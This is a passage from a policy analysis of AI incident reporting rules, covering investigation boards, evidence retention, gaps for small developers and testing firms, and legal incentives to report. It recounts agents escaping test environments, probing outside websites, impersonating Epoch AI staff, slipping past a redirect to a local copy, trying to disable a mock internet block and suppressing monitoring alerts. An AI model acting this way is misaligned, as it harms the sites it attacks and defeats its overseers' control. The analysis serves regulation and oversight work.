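The framework is harder to apply to harms that are small individually but large in total. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases by treating the individual harms as one cluster. But they found that neither case reached "severe" in any single category on the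 scale they used, which has no rule for adding moderate scores across categories. The escalation therefore depended on their judgement of the total, and another assessor could have stopped at "alert".

Gomez and colleagues argue that the EU and Californian rules miss more, because they assess incidents one at a time and usually require confirmed harm. A developer may see its model give someone help with a weapon but not see what that person does next. The hospital that later treats the victims may never learn that a model was involved. Some legal tests are also hard to apply to the data a developer has. To check automatically for an "infringement" of fundamental rights, a developer would first need a list of every relevant legal obligation and a description of what a breach of each would look like in the logs.

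A harm that never stops is harder still to handle, because it meets the test for international spread every day. Officials would either raise a permanent alarm or never raise one. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which set a tolerance for fraud losses and report when losses exceed it. Suppose 7 in every 10,000 of a chatbot's weekly users normally show signs of crisis and the regulator sets the limit at 9. The company would file no special report while the rate stayed at 7, but it would have to report a rise to 12 after an update. Companies would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts risk factors for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with them only partly.

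Under-detection weakens the framework because officials can only escalate incidents they know about. All ten test cases were already documented, so the test shows how the criteria sort known incidents but not how many incidents would never reach the first step. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered one of the escalated cases, a set of Russian influence campaigns that even pooled data from every developer would not have revealed. The same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. The team recommends exercises with outside participants. No government appears to have adopted the framework yet.

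### Who should investigate

GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Its main example is the Hugging Face breach. Voluntary investigations of that breach produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. EU law does not require an independent external investigation. The AI Office can demand information from a developer and evaluate its model, but it is not required to do either.

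Critics told CyberScoop that AI companies have too much control over investigations of their own breaches, given their potential conflicts of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The US federal key practices recommend independent external auditors, but each company would choose its own. In March 2024, CSET proposed a separate agency to investigate AI incidents. In autumn 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills proposing investigation boards, described in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* and Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*.

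| | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Ed Markey, Democrat | Representatives Morgan Luttrell, Republican, and Ritchie Torres, Democrat |
| Introduced | September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Location | Independent federal body | Inside CISA |
| Evidence | Power to subpoena | Rules on access to information |
| Decision to investigate | Major incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Set criteria and a majority vote |
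| Powers over companies | Not a regulator | No regulation, enforcement or findings of liability |

Both boards would focus on cybersecurity, so they might not cover some control incidents. For example, the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police involved no hacking, but an investigator could learn as much from it as from a hack.

One objection is cost, which depends mostly on how many incidents qualify. If each investigation took five specialists two months, a board would need about 200 full-time specialists to investigate every incident at the Mitiga executive's estimated rate of 80 control incidents in four months. It would need ten if it investigated one incident in 20. Even ten could be hard to recruit, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies under investigation. Another House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would set up a CISA pilot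 to recruit AI specialists from companies and universities.

Secrecy is the more difficult objection. Investigators would see unreleased models, customers' data and how an agent escaped, and a detailed public account could help someone repeat the escape. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an online forum post, suggests telling the public whether the company has paused access, who is investigating and when to expect the next update, while giving the technical detail to officials and evaluators. This seems workable, but outsiders would find it hard to check a board that publishes very little. Markey's bill would require the board to publish its findings.

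### Keeping the evidence

Independent investigators can examine only what the company has kept. GovAI wants rules that specify which data frontier developers must preserve. The federal key practices offer a partial list. According to The Vanguard USA, they call for developers to keep model weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments as far as an investigation needs them.

Investigators also need the original logs, because a model may behave differently when they rerun it under similar conditions. If an agent breaks out once in 1,000 attempts, investigators who repeat the task 100 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing a breakout.

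A duty to preserve data after an incident comes too late if the company has already deleted the data. At least half of the incidents on Manifold's list took 70 days or more to become public, so a company that kept logs for only 60 days could have lost the record of the agent's first action in those cases. Developers would need to keep logs by default for longer than incidents usually take to surface, and freeze the relevant ones as soon as they suspect an incident. Changing the system can also destroy evidence, so Article 73 bars a provider from altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has told the authorities.

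A frontier developer can afford the storage. At a generous one megabyte each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would fill 481 terabytes, which costs roughly $10,000 a month at ordinary cloud prices. Snapshots of weights and test environments would add to the cost. Confidentiality is a greater difficulty, because transcripts may contain medical questions, passwords or trade secrets. The NIST workshop's participants recognised this tension between investigation and confidentiality. Developers could compromise by keeping full records of internal tests, which contain little data from outsiders, and keeping customers' conversations for a shorter time unless a monitor flags them.

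### Checking that the fix works

GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and following up to make sure they do. At present a company can largely assess its own fixes. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, the developer describes its corrective measures in its own final report.

The federal practices are voluntary but set a useful minimum. Before restarting agents, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. An authority could go further by asking a developer to rerun the original task in a copy of its environment, with the fix in place, and submit the result. It could ask for another rerun some months later, in case the fix has been undone. For example, an Anthropic team that needs the internet for a new test might restore the live access that the company switched off.

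### How lessons reach other developers

Large developers share information privately mainly under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents. This makes sharing safer for the sender, because competitors are not allowed to use the information to improve their products in other ways.

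The only evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Forum itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, states that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It does not state how many items members have shared or who shared them. Earlier, in November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that details of the agreement's implementation and use "are unclear".

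The agreement may also not cover some of the lessons of 2026. Its categories include dangerous capabilities such as autonomy, so they would probably cover a discovery that agents can escape a certain kind of test. But they might not cover a discovery that a contractor had accidentally connected the test machines to the internet, although another developer could be making the same mistake.

Public disclosure has worked better so far. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and AISI had disclosed their own incidents. The timing suggests the announcement prompted others to search their logs, though the Forum's members may also have warned one another privately.

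MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, opened a separate AI Incident Sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations report attacks on AI systems, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with other participants. The scheme builds on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI. It therefore suits reports of a stolen or tricked model better than reports of an agent that broke out by itself. MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides for NIST's workshop, lists ATLAS among existing resources, but this does not show that developers submit incidents.

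### Who should coordinate

NIST held its workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. It published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. The workshop did not settle who should coordinate the response to an AI incident. NIST's notice of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as future work.

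Participants said coordination is difficult because model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control some of the technical records or the ability to make repairs, and an organisation that bought its AI through a reseller may have no direct route to the developer. Participants wanted contracts to include incident notification, audit rights and commitments to keep evidence, along with common formats for reports. The Future Society's experts described the same division of knowledge and added that confidentiality clauses often keep the parties from seeing one another's data.

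Better contracts would help a hospital that bought an AI system, but not one that someone else's agent broke into, because it has no contract with the developer. A public body has to link those victims to the developer, and American proposals differ on which body that should be. Moran's bill would send reports to the Department of Commerce, which could share them with intelligence agencies and the police. Luttrell and Torres would have CISA investigate, and Markey would create a new body. The federal key practices already divide reports among NIST, the NSA and CISA.

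NIST's own plans focus more on offering guidance than on directing others. It intends to set up a community of interest on incident management and to convene Task Group 8, a group within its AI consortium that covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. It also plans to update its main incident response guide, SP 800-61. One part would cover attacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. MeriTalk notes that the road map sets no deadlines.

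## Why smaller developers are missing from the data

Nearly all the agent incidents that became public in 2026 involved models from a few large developers. The four most recent entries in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October, concern Anthropic and OpenAI. One of them is an attempted break-in at a Canadian government website. Researchers suspected that OpenAI's agents were responsible but could not confirm it.

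Smaller companies also run AI agents, but the public record contains little about their failures. Some of these companies may have had no incidents. The lack of reports from the rest has three possible explanations, each with its own remedies.

| Why no report arrives | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The law does not cover the company | A start-up sells an agent that runs on another company's model | A wider duty, or reports from someone else |
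| The law covers the company, but it does not comply | A developer does not know that it has to report | Registration, reminders and penalties |
| Nobody at the company notices the incident | No one reads the agent's logs | Monitoring software, or reports from victims |

### Size thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Neither the presumption nor the designation depends on the developer's revenue.

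California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher than Europe's, at more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to incident reporting in Europe but not in California. Under SB 53, a company that has trained or begun to train a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

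Many of SB 53's duties apply regardless of a company's revenue. The list below follows *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill from the month the legislature passed it.

| Duty in California | Frontier developer with $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
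| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Respect the protections for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Keep unredacted copies of redacted documents for five years | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | No | Yes |
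| Give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns | No | Yes |

A small frontier developer therefore has to report the same incidents as OpenAI, by the same deadlines. But the state does not receive regular reports on its internal risks, which could reveal problems that do not meet the high bar for an incident. Few companies are likely to be in this position. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, paired the same amount of computing power with a training cost above $100 million, and not many companies with modest revenue can spend that much.

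New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but sold nothing, would have to report a critical safety incident to California but not to New York. Illinois's SB 315 has requirements similar to New York's and appears to use the same revenue threshold.

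Revenue is also a slow measure. If a company's revenue jumps from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, California will not treat it as large until 2028, even though its number of users may have grown just as fast.

California's legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, then raised it in response to the bill's opponents. They also excluded models below the computing threshold, though the law encourages developers to report incidents involving those models voluntarily. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year whether to change the definitions.

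Federal law could override all of these state rules. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft bill that would bar states from requiring AI companies to report incidents. He says Anthropic had been circulating it. Under that draft, the gap would extend to larger companies.

### Companies that no threshold reaches

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model never reaches a computing threshold, because it trains little or nothing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab on New York's law. By early 2026, they write, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the agents people downloaded were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling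 a computer.

Matias and Zhang want the law to take into account an agent's autonomy, the setting in which it works and the tools it can use. A small model that manages a hospital's servers with an administrator's password can do more damage than a much larger frontier model that summarises meeting notes. The American state laws do not cover the smaller model, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems would cover it only if the product fell within one of the listed sensitive uses.

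Companies that modify open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, mostly fall outside the rules too. California's definition depends on how much computing power the company itself has used. A company that retrains a downloaded model with 10²⁴ operations has used 1% of the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on its developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that is 10²⁵, far more than ordinary customisation needs.

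The original developer is still covered, but it may know nothing about the incident because the model is running on someone else's computers. Matias and Zhang consider this a reason to spread reporting duties along the whole supply chain. They also cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used publicly available models to power a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If a criminal released such a worm, no developer would have logs of it, and the first reports would come from the victims.

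Testing firms don't train frontier models, so these definitions do not cover them either, although several of the 2026 incidents happened in their test environments. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached outside systems during its tests. The four companies disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

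Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a company name for a test without realising that it matched a real domain. The test environment also had internet access, and in a few runs models targeted the real site. Irregular timed its post so that it and the affected parties could finish their own disclosures.

Irregular regards the four companies' breaches as one issue. If it had been required to report to an authority, officials could have known in July that incidents at four developers were connected, and could have asked other testing firms to check their invented names and internet settings. Instead, the connection became clear only after the last of four separate announcements. Anthropic says all four of its own incidents happened in tests built by a single evaluation partner, so an authority that collects reports only from developers would have to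 find such a link itself.

### The Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI case

In October 2026 a small testing company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether AI agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told them to find the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and never to give up. According to Trajectory, the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch has not independently verified this. The dates below come from TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*.

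| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 October | About 40 agents probed Epoch's live website. Epoch noticed, and gave them a way to send messages to its staff |
| The next morning | Trajectory, which had found the activity by rereading the agents' transcripts, told Epoch. They agreed to continue on a local copy of the site |
| 23 October | Some agents worked out that they were on a copy and found their way back to the live site |
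| From 26 October | Epoch took part in further tests, knowing that the agents would have internet access. They reached the live site again |
| November | Both organisations published accounts |

On the first day, the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages in three hours, some of them in the names of real Epoch employees. They got no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026).

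No law appears to have required anyone to report this event. Trajectory had not trained a frontier model. Google had, but nobody was hurt and the agents did no serious damage, so the event did not meet the European or Californian definition. Epoch could have filled in California's public form, but officials would have had to conclude that the event did not qualify. The federal key practices come closest to covering it, because the agents that evaded the redirect on 23 October probably caused a control incident, which the agencies would have liked someone to report voluntarily.

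Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, writes that no regulator has a mandate to ask for such reports. The European AI Office could probably ask Google for information about its model, but it has no comparable power over Trajectory, which held the transcripts and knew the agents' instructions.

The case is also an example of a small organisation losing track of its agents. Neely, a business adviser, notes that Trajectory's own account includes a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. A large company can usually find someone to cover. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory also admitted that it had lacked Epoch's permission and sufficient safeguards, and now recommends running such tests in strictly isolated environments even when they don't involve hacking.

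Epoch has proposed, as minimum standards, that testing firms get informed consent from a system's owner before a test, actively monitor the test, and report fully afterwards. The reporting standard would help a regulator only if it specified where to send the reports. Neely thinks both organisations stayed honest because each was certain the other would publish. That works when the victim is a research organisation that studies AI. If the agents had probed a shoe shop's website, the owner might have noticed only unusually high traffic that night.

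### Silence from companies that the law does cover

An authority can't recognise non-compliance unless it knows who should be reporting. New York's registration portal will give the state a list of large developers from January 2027. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and $3 million for later ones. The state may also act against companies that fail to register, although its spokesperson would not explain how.

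Smaller frontier developers in California have no equivalent register. A developer that has never heard of the reporting form would look the same in the data as one with no incidents to report. Regulators could tell them apart inexpensively by requiring a nil return, a short yearly statement that the company has looked for reportable incidents and found none. This would also require someone at the company to read the definition of a reportable incident once a year. Regulators could then telephone the companies that file nothing.

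Undetected incidents are harder to deal with because the company can't declare an incident it doesn't know about. The *Code of Practice* is based on the premise that a developer has to collect information before an incident, since the evidence may be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time the developer becomes aware of it. A company that is exempt from reporting has no such reason to keep its logs, so the exemption may also leave investigators without evidence they later want.

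Large developers can search for incidents on a scale that small ones can't. When Anthropic scanned its transcripts, it passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. At a hypothetical five cents per review, that would cost $460,000. A small company with 1% as many transcripts to review would pay $4,600. But it would still need an engineer who could build the scan and recognize a breakout, and that cost doesn't fall with company size.

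Being large doesn't guarantee that a developer will detect incidents either. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had used hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face as early as 13 May, two months before the main breach. OpenAI says it had disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went beyond what its report described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders published them.

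Outsiders who look for incidents mostly look for ones involving large developers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites after hearing of rogue agents elsewhere and found unauthorised edits. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the Foundation said it had focused on agents operated by OpenAI. That was sensible, since researchers already knew what OpenAI's agents looked like. An agent from an unknown start-up would have been much harder to recognise, and its edits might have passed for ordinary spam.

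Cybersecurity data has the same problem. In the British government's 2024 survey of cybersecurity breaches, 50% of businesses said they had identified a breach or attack in the previous year, compared with 74% of large businesses. Attackers may prefer large targets, but large businesses also employ people to watch for attacks, and figures like these can't separate the two effects.

### What reporting costs, and the case for an exemption

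The usual argument for exempting small companies is that much of the cost of reporting is fixed. Suppose it costs every company $400,000 a year to monitor agents, store logs, get legal advice and file reports.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 8% |
| $40 million | 1% |
| $100 million | 0.4% |
| $500 million | 0.08% |

For the company with $5 million in revenue, 8% may be the salaries of two engineers who might otherwise be fixing the faults that cause incidents. But on these figures, the burden is light at $100 million, the revenue threshold that California's legislators dropped. Cost alone would justify exempting companies below perhaps $40 million, but not one with $400 million.

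Real compliance costs are only partly fixed. A 2019 economic assessment for California's attorney general estimated that complying with the state's new privacy law would initially cost $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. That comes to $5,000 per employee for a company of ten and $400 per employee for a company of 5,000. These were forecasts made before the law took effect, and privacy compliance involves different work from incident reporting, so they support the argument that compliance costs smaller companies more per employee, but not the $400,000 figure.

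Investigations can also be expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which it received free, on its outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. That this figure matches the hypothetical annual cost above is a coincidence. Few incidents would need such a large investigation, but a start-up could not pay for one.

There are better arguments for an exemption than cost. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that sweeping requirements would burden developers and produce information that is not very useful. He would concentrate on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. A small team of officials may well learn more from 50 careful reports by companies with the most capable models than from 5,000 hurried ones about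 minor chatbot errors, such as giving the wrong opening hours. A rule that only large companies can afford to follow could also strengthen their market position.

Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. If he is right, large developers have a commercial interest in getting small ones to report. Airlines benefit in the same way from accident figures that cover the whole industry.

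Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society suggests basing the duty to report on how serious an event is. Companies would have to report events such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. This addresses Thierer's concern better than a revenue threshold does, because it removes the trivial reports and keeps the serious ones regardless of who files them. If a report took 40 hours of work at $150 an hour, it would cost the small company $6,000, or 0.12% of its revenue, in a year with one serious event, and nothing in other years.

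A sensible compromise would exempt small companies from ongoing duties, such as safety frameworks and quarterly summaries, but still require them to report serious incidents they know about. California already applies this rule to developers above its computing threshold, and could extend it to testing firms and companies that operate autonomous agents.

### How the gap distorts the figures

As an invented example, suppose that small companies account for 20% of all use of AI agents and that their agents cause incidents three times as often as large companies' agents. Suppose also that small companies report 10% of their incidents and large companies report 90%. For 100 units of use, with one incident per unit at large companies and three at small ones, the figures are as follows.

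| | Large companies | Small companies | Small companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Incidents | 80 | 60 | 43% |
| Reports | 72 | 6 | 8% |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1 | 3 | |
| Reports per unit of use | 0.9 | 0.3 | |

Small companies cause 43% of the incidents but appear in 8% of the reports. An official who calculated incident rates from the reports would conclude that small companies' agents are a third as dangerous as large companies' agents, when they are actually three times as dangerous.

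Small companies would be underrepresented in the data even if they had the same incident rate as large ones. They would cause 20% of the incidents but appear in only about 3% of the reports. Nobody has established that their rate is higher, and many of them sell narrow products that can't do much harm.

Missing reports also distort trends. Suppose customers move to cheaper agents, and small companies' share of use doubles to 40% while everything else stays the same. Incidents rise 29%, from 140 to 180 (60 at large companies and 120 at small ones). Reports fall from 78 to 66 because more of the incidents now happen where few people report them, so the authority would announce a 15% improvement.

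Readers could just as easily mistake better reporting for a decline in safety. If a publicity campaign persuaded small companies to report half their incidents instead of a tenth, the total would rise from 78 reports to 102 with no change in safety. Officials should therefore publish separate figures for large and small companies, and include a warning with any combined total.

Statisticians can correct for uneven reporting by dividing each group's reports by its reporting rate. In the example, 72 ÷ 0.9 = 80 and 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60, which are the true figures. But nobody knows the reporting rate of small companies. If officials assumed 20% instead of 10%, they would estimate 30 incidents instead of 60 and put small companies' share at 27%. Chance adds more uncertainty. A count of six reports is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about two to 13, which becomes roughly 20 to 130 incidents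 after dividing by 0.1.

Missing reports from small companies also bias what the authority learns about the causes of incidents. Large developers' reports in 2026 were mostly about agents that escaped their test environments. A small company is more likely to have trouble with an agent that a customer has given too many permissions. If the authority based its guidance on the reports it received, it would tell everyone to isolate their test environments, and might have little advice for a company whose agent had deleted a customer's files.

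### Ways to fill the gap

A shorter form would save small companies very little. California's form requires only four things. If $20,000 of the $400,000 went to writing and checking reports, a form half as long would save $10,000, and the burden on a company with $5 million in revenue would fall from 8% of revenue to 7.8%.

Free software could save much more by doing some of the monitoring. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting. For example, popular tools for building agents could include a log that is on by default, an alert when an agent contacts a system outside its permitted list, and a button that turns the log entry into a draft report. If this removed $250,000 of the annual cost, the burden at $5 million would fall to 3%. Someone would have to pay for maintenance, and the monitoring would have to run where the agent can't reach it. In Trajectory's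 later, isolated tests, some agents tried to switch off a mock control that blocked internet access, according to Tom's Hardware.

The EU's simplified route helps few small developers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", the next size up. It also mentions that they may be exempt from some of its reporting commitments, though they can still follow them voluntarily. But the Code's safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and few small companies train one. The chapter does not cover AI systems built on those models, so the agent makers gain nothing from it. An exemption also gives the authority less information than a shorter report would. Article 55 of the AI Act makes no exception for size, so a small developer that skipped the Code's procedure would still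 have to report serious incidents in some other way.

Reports from suppliers would cover far more companies, because one large supplier may serve thousands of agent makers. Trajectory's agents used Gemini through Google's interface, so Google's computers handled every request, and Google could in principle have noticed that some of the agents were posing as another organisation's staff. Suppose that 70% of small companies' incidents involve models that run on a large supplier's computers, that suppliers notice and report half of those, and that small companies report a tenth of the other 30% themselves. In the earlier example, the authority would then receive about 23 reports about small companies instead of six. Their share of all reports would rise from 8% to 24%, which is much closer to 43% but still well below it.

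A supplier usually sees requests but not their consequences. It may know that an agent sent a command to delete files but not whether the customer wanted them deleted, so its reports would include false alarms. Suppliers would also have to read more of their customers' traffic, some of it confidential, and a customer who disliked that could move to an open-weight model on its own computers, out of any supplier's view. The Code already encourages developers of the largest models to agree on sharing safety information with companies that modify their models or build on them. An authority could start by asking that these agreements require each side to tell the other about incidents.

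Victims can report harm caused by a company of any size. Epoch noticed the agents on its site before Trajectory told it whose they were. A form for victims therefore can't require the name of the developer or the model, and has to ask for what victims do have, such as times, network addresses and copies of messages. California's mechanism is open to the public but uses the same threshold as developers' reports, so someone in Epoch's position would first have to argue that a catastrophe was involved. Incidents without a victim would still go unreported.

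A sampling survey could measure the gap directly. Suppose 2,000 small companies operate agents. The authority picks 200 at random, requires them to answer a short questionnaire about the past year, and learns that 30 had at least one incident. The estimate for all 2,000 is 300 companies, with a margin of error of about 100. The other 1,800 companies have no paperwork that year. If the authority also asks whether each incident was reported, it can estimate the reporting rate it needs to correct its other figures.

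The survey of 200 companies would count only incidents that the companies had noticed. With permission, the authority could examine the logs of 20 of them to see how often incidents had gone unnoticed. Answering the survey has to be compulsory, because companies that have had many incidents may be the least willing to reply. A survey also suits common failures better than rare ones. If two of the 2,000 companies had a severe incident, a sample of 200 would have an 81% chance of including neither. An authority that wants to hear about severe incidents would therefore still need to require companies of every size to report them.

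## What makes developers report candidly

A company with a clear duty to report still decides how hard to look for incidents and how frankly to describe them. In 2026, AI companies disclosed many agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and some only after independent researchers had found them, according to a Reuters story published by CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

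### Two separate delays

In one of those cases, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In another, an Anthropic model sent the false murder tip to Philadelphia police.

| | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Philadelphia tip | July 2026 | Late September 2026 | Early October 2026 |

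*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) is the source for the Philadelphia dates and reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

A legal deadline that starts at discovery limits only the second delay. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the Philadelphia tip, so a 15-day rule would have required a report by day 87, and a 72-hour rule like New York's by day 75. If Anthropic had noticed the tip in half that time, even the 15-day rule would have required a report by day 51.

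Such a deadline can also discourage companies from searching their records. After Anthropic reviewed its records and disclosed the tip, the police and the White House criticised the company. A competitor that never reviewed its records would have had nothing to report or apologise for.

One solution is to count the reporting period from when the company should have known about the incident. US health privacy rules already treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day it would have known about it by exercising reasonable diligence. If AI developers had to scan their agents' outside connections every week, the 15 days for the Philadelphia tip would have started by 25 July and ended by 9 August.

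The regulator would have to specify what a diligent company monitors. Participants in NIST's May workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss unauthorised actions by AI agents, ExecutiveGov reported. A company could therefore run all the usual security software and still discover such actions two months late.

### How a report can be used against its author

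Hoefer points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need those details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove what the company knew and when.

Suppose a developer reports in March that an agent got past a firewall because engineers had postponed a repair. In June another agent uses the same weakness to enter a hospital's network. The hospital sues, and has to show that the developer knew of the danger and failed to act reasonably. The developer's own March report is strong evidence of both.

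A cautious lawyer would have cut the March report down to "an agent reached an external network because of a configuration issue". That sentence is true and meets a requirement for a short, plain description, but an official could not classify the cause from it, and another developer would not learn to check for postponed repairs.

Withholding incidents also carries legal risk. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites both the company's report that agents could suppress monitoring alerts and the losses of control that OpenAI left out of its public count.

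On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department also published guidance on how federal prosecutors will judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that an official cited limits on agents' authority, real-time monitoring and independent testing as responsible practices. A developer that admits in an incident report that nobody was monitoring its agent would give prosecutors evidence that it lacked one of these practices.

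### When silence is cheaper

A simple calculation shows how large a fine has to be to change a company's decision. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million in legal claims, extra work and lost customers. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays the same $10 million plus a fine. On average, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of exposure is above this level:

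10 ÷ (10 + fine in millions of dollars)

Maximum fines vary widely. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report but face no fine under that law if they don't. New York can impose fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

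| Maximum fine | Chance of exposure above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None, because the event falls below the legal threshold | Reporting is never cheaper |
| $1 million (California) | 91% |
| $3 million (New York, repeated violations) | 77% |
| $600 million (EU, company with $20 billion in turnover) | 1.6% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, and many companies would obey the law without doing this calculation. Exposure can also cost a company more if it hid the incident, because customers and courts tend to be harsher on concealment. If being caught cost $30 million before the fine instead of $10 million, the Californian figure would fall from 91% to 32%.

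Even a very large fine can only make a company file a report, which may still be vague. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019), a paper on what computer security could learn from aviation, cites research by Laube and Böhme that found companies have too little incentive to take part in mandatory reporting of security incidents. It adds that such schemes usually lack a public database of incidents and recommendations, so a company that reports gets little in return.

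Authorities can also lower the cost of reporting or raise the chance of exposure. Most of the legal proposals concern the first.

### Confidentiality and limits on use

| Remedy | What it protects against | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public records laws | Requests for the report from journalists, competitors and the public | Action by the authority, and court orders for the company's own copy |
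| Limit on the authority's use of the report | Penalties based on the report | Lawsuits by victims, and penalties based on other evidence |
| Ban on using the report in lawsuits | The report as evidence for a plaintiff | Proof of the same facts from logs and witnesses |
| Safe harbour | Some or all of the penalty for the event itself | Action over serious or deliberate events, which most schemes exclude |

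California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. This reduces the risk of public embarrassment for developers but does little about their legal risk, because the authorities most likely to penalise them can still read the reports.

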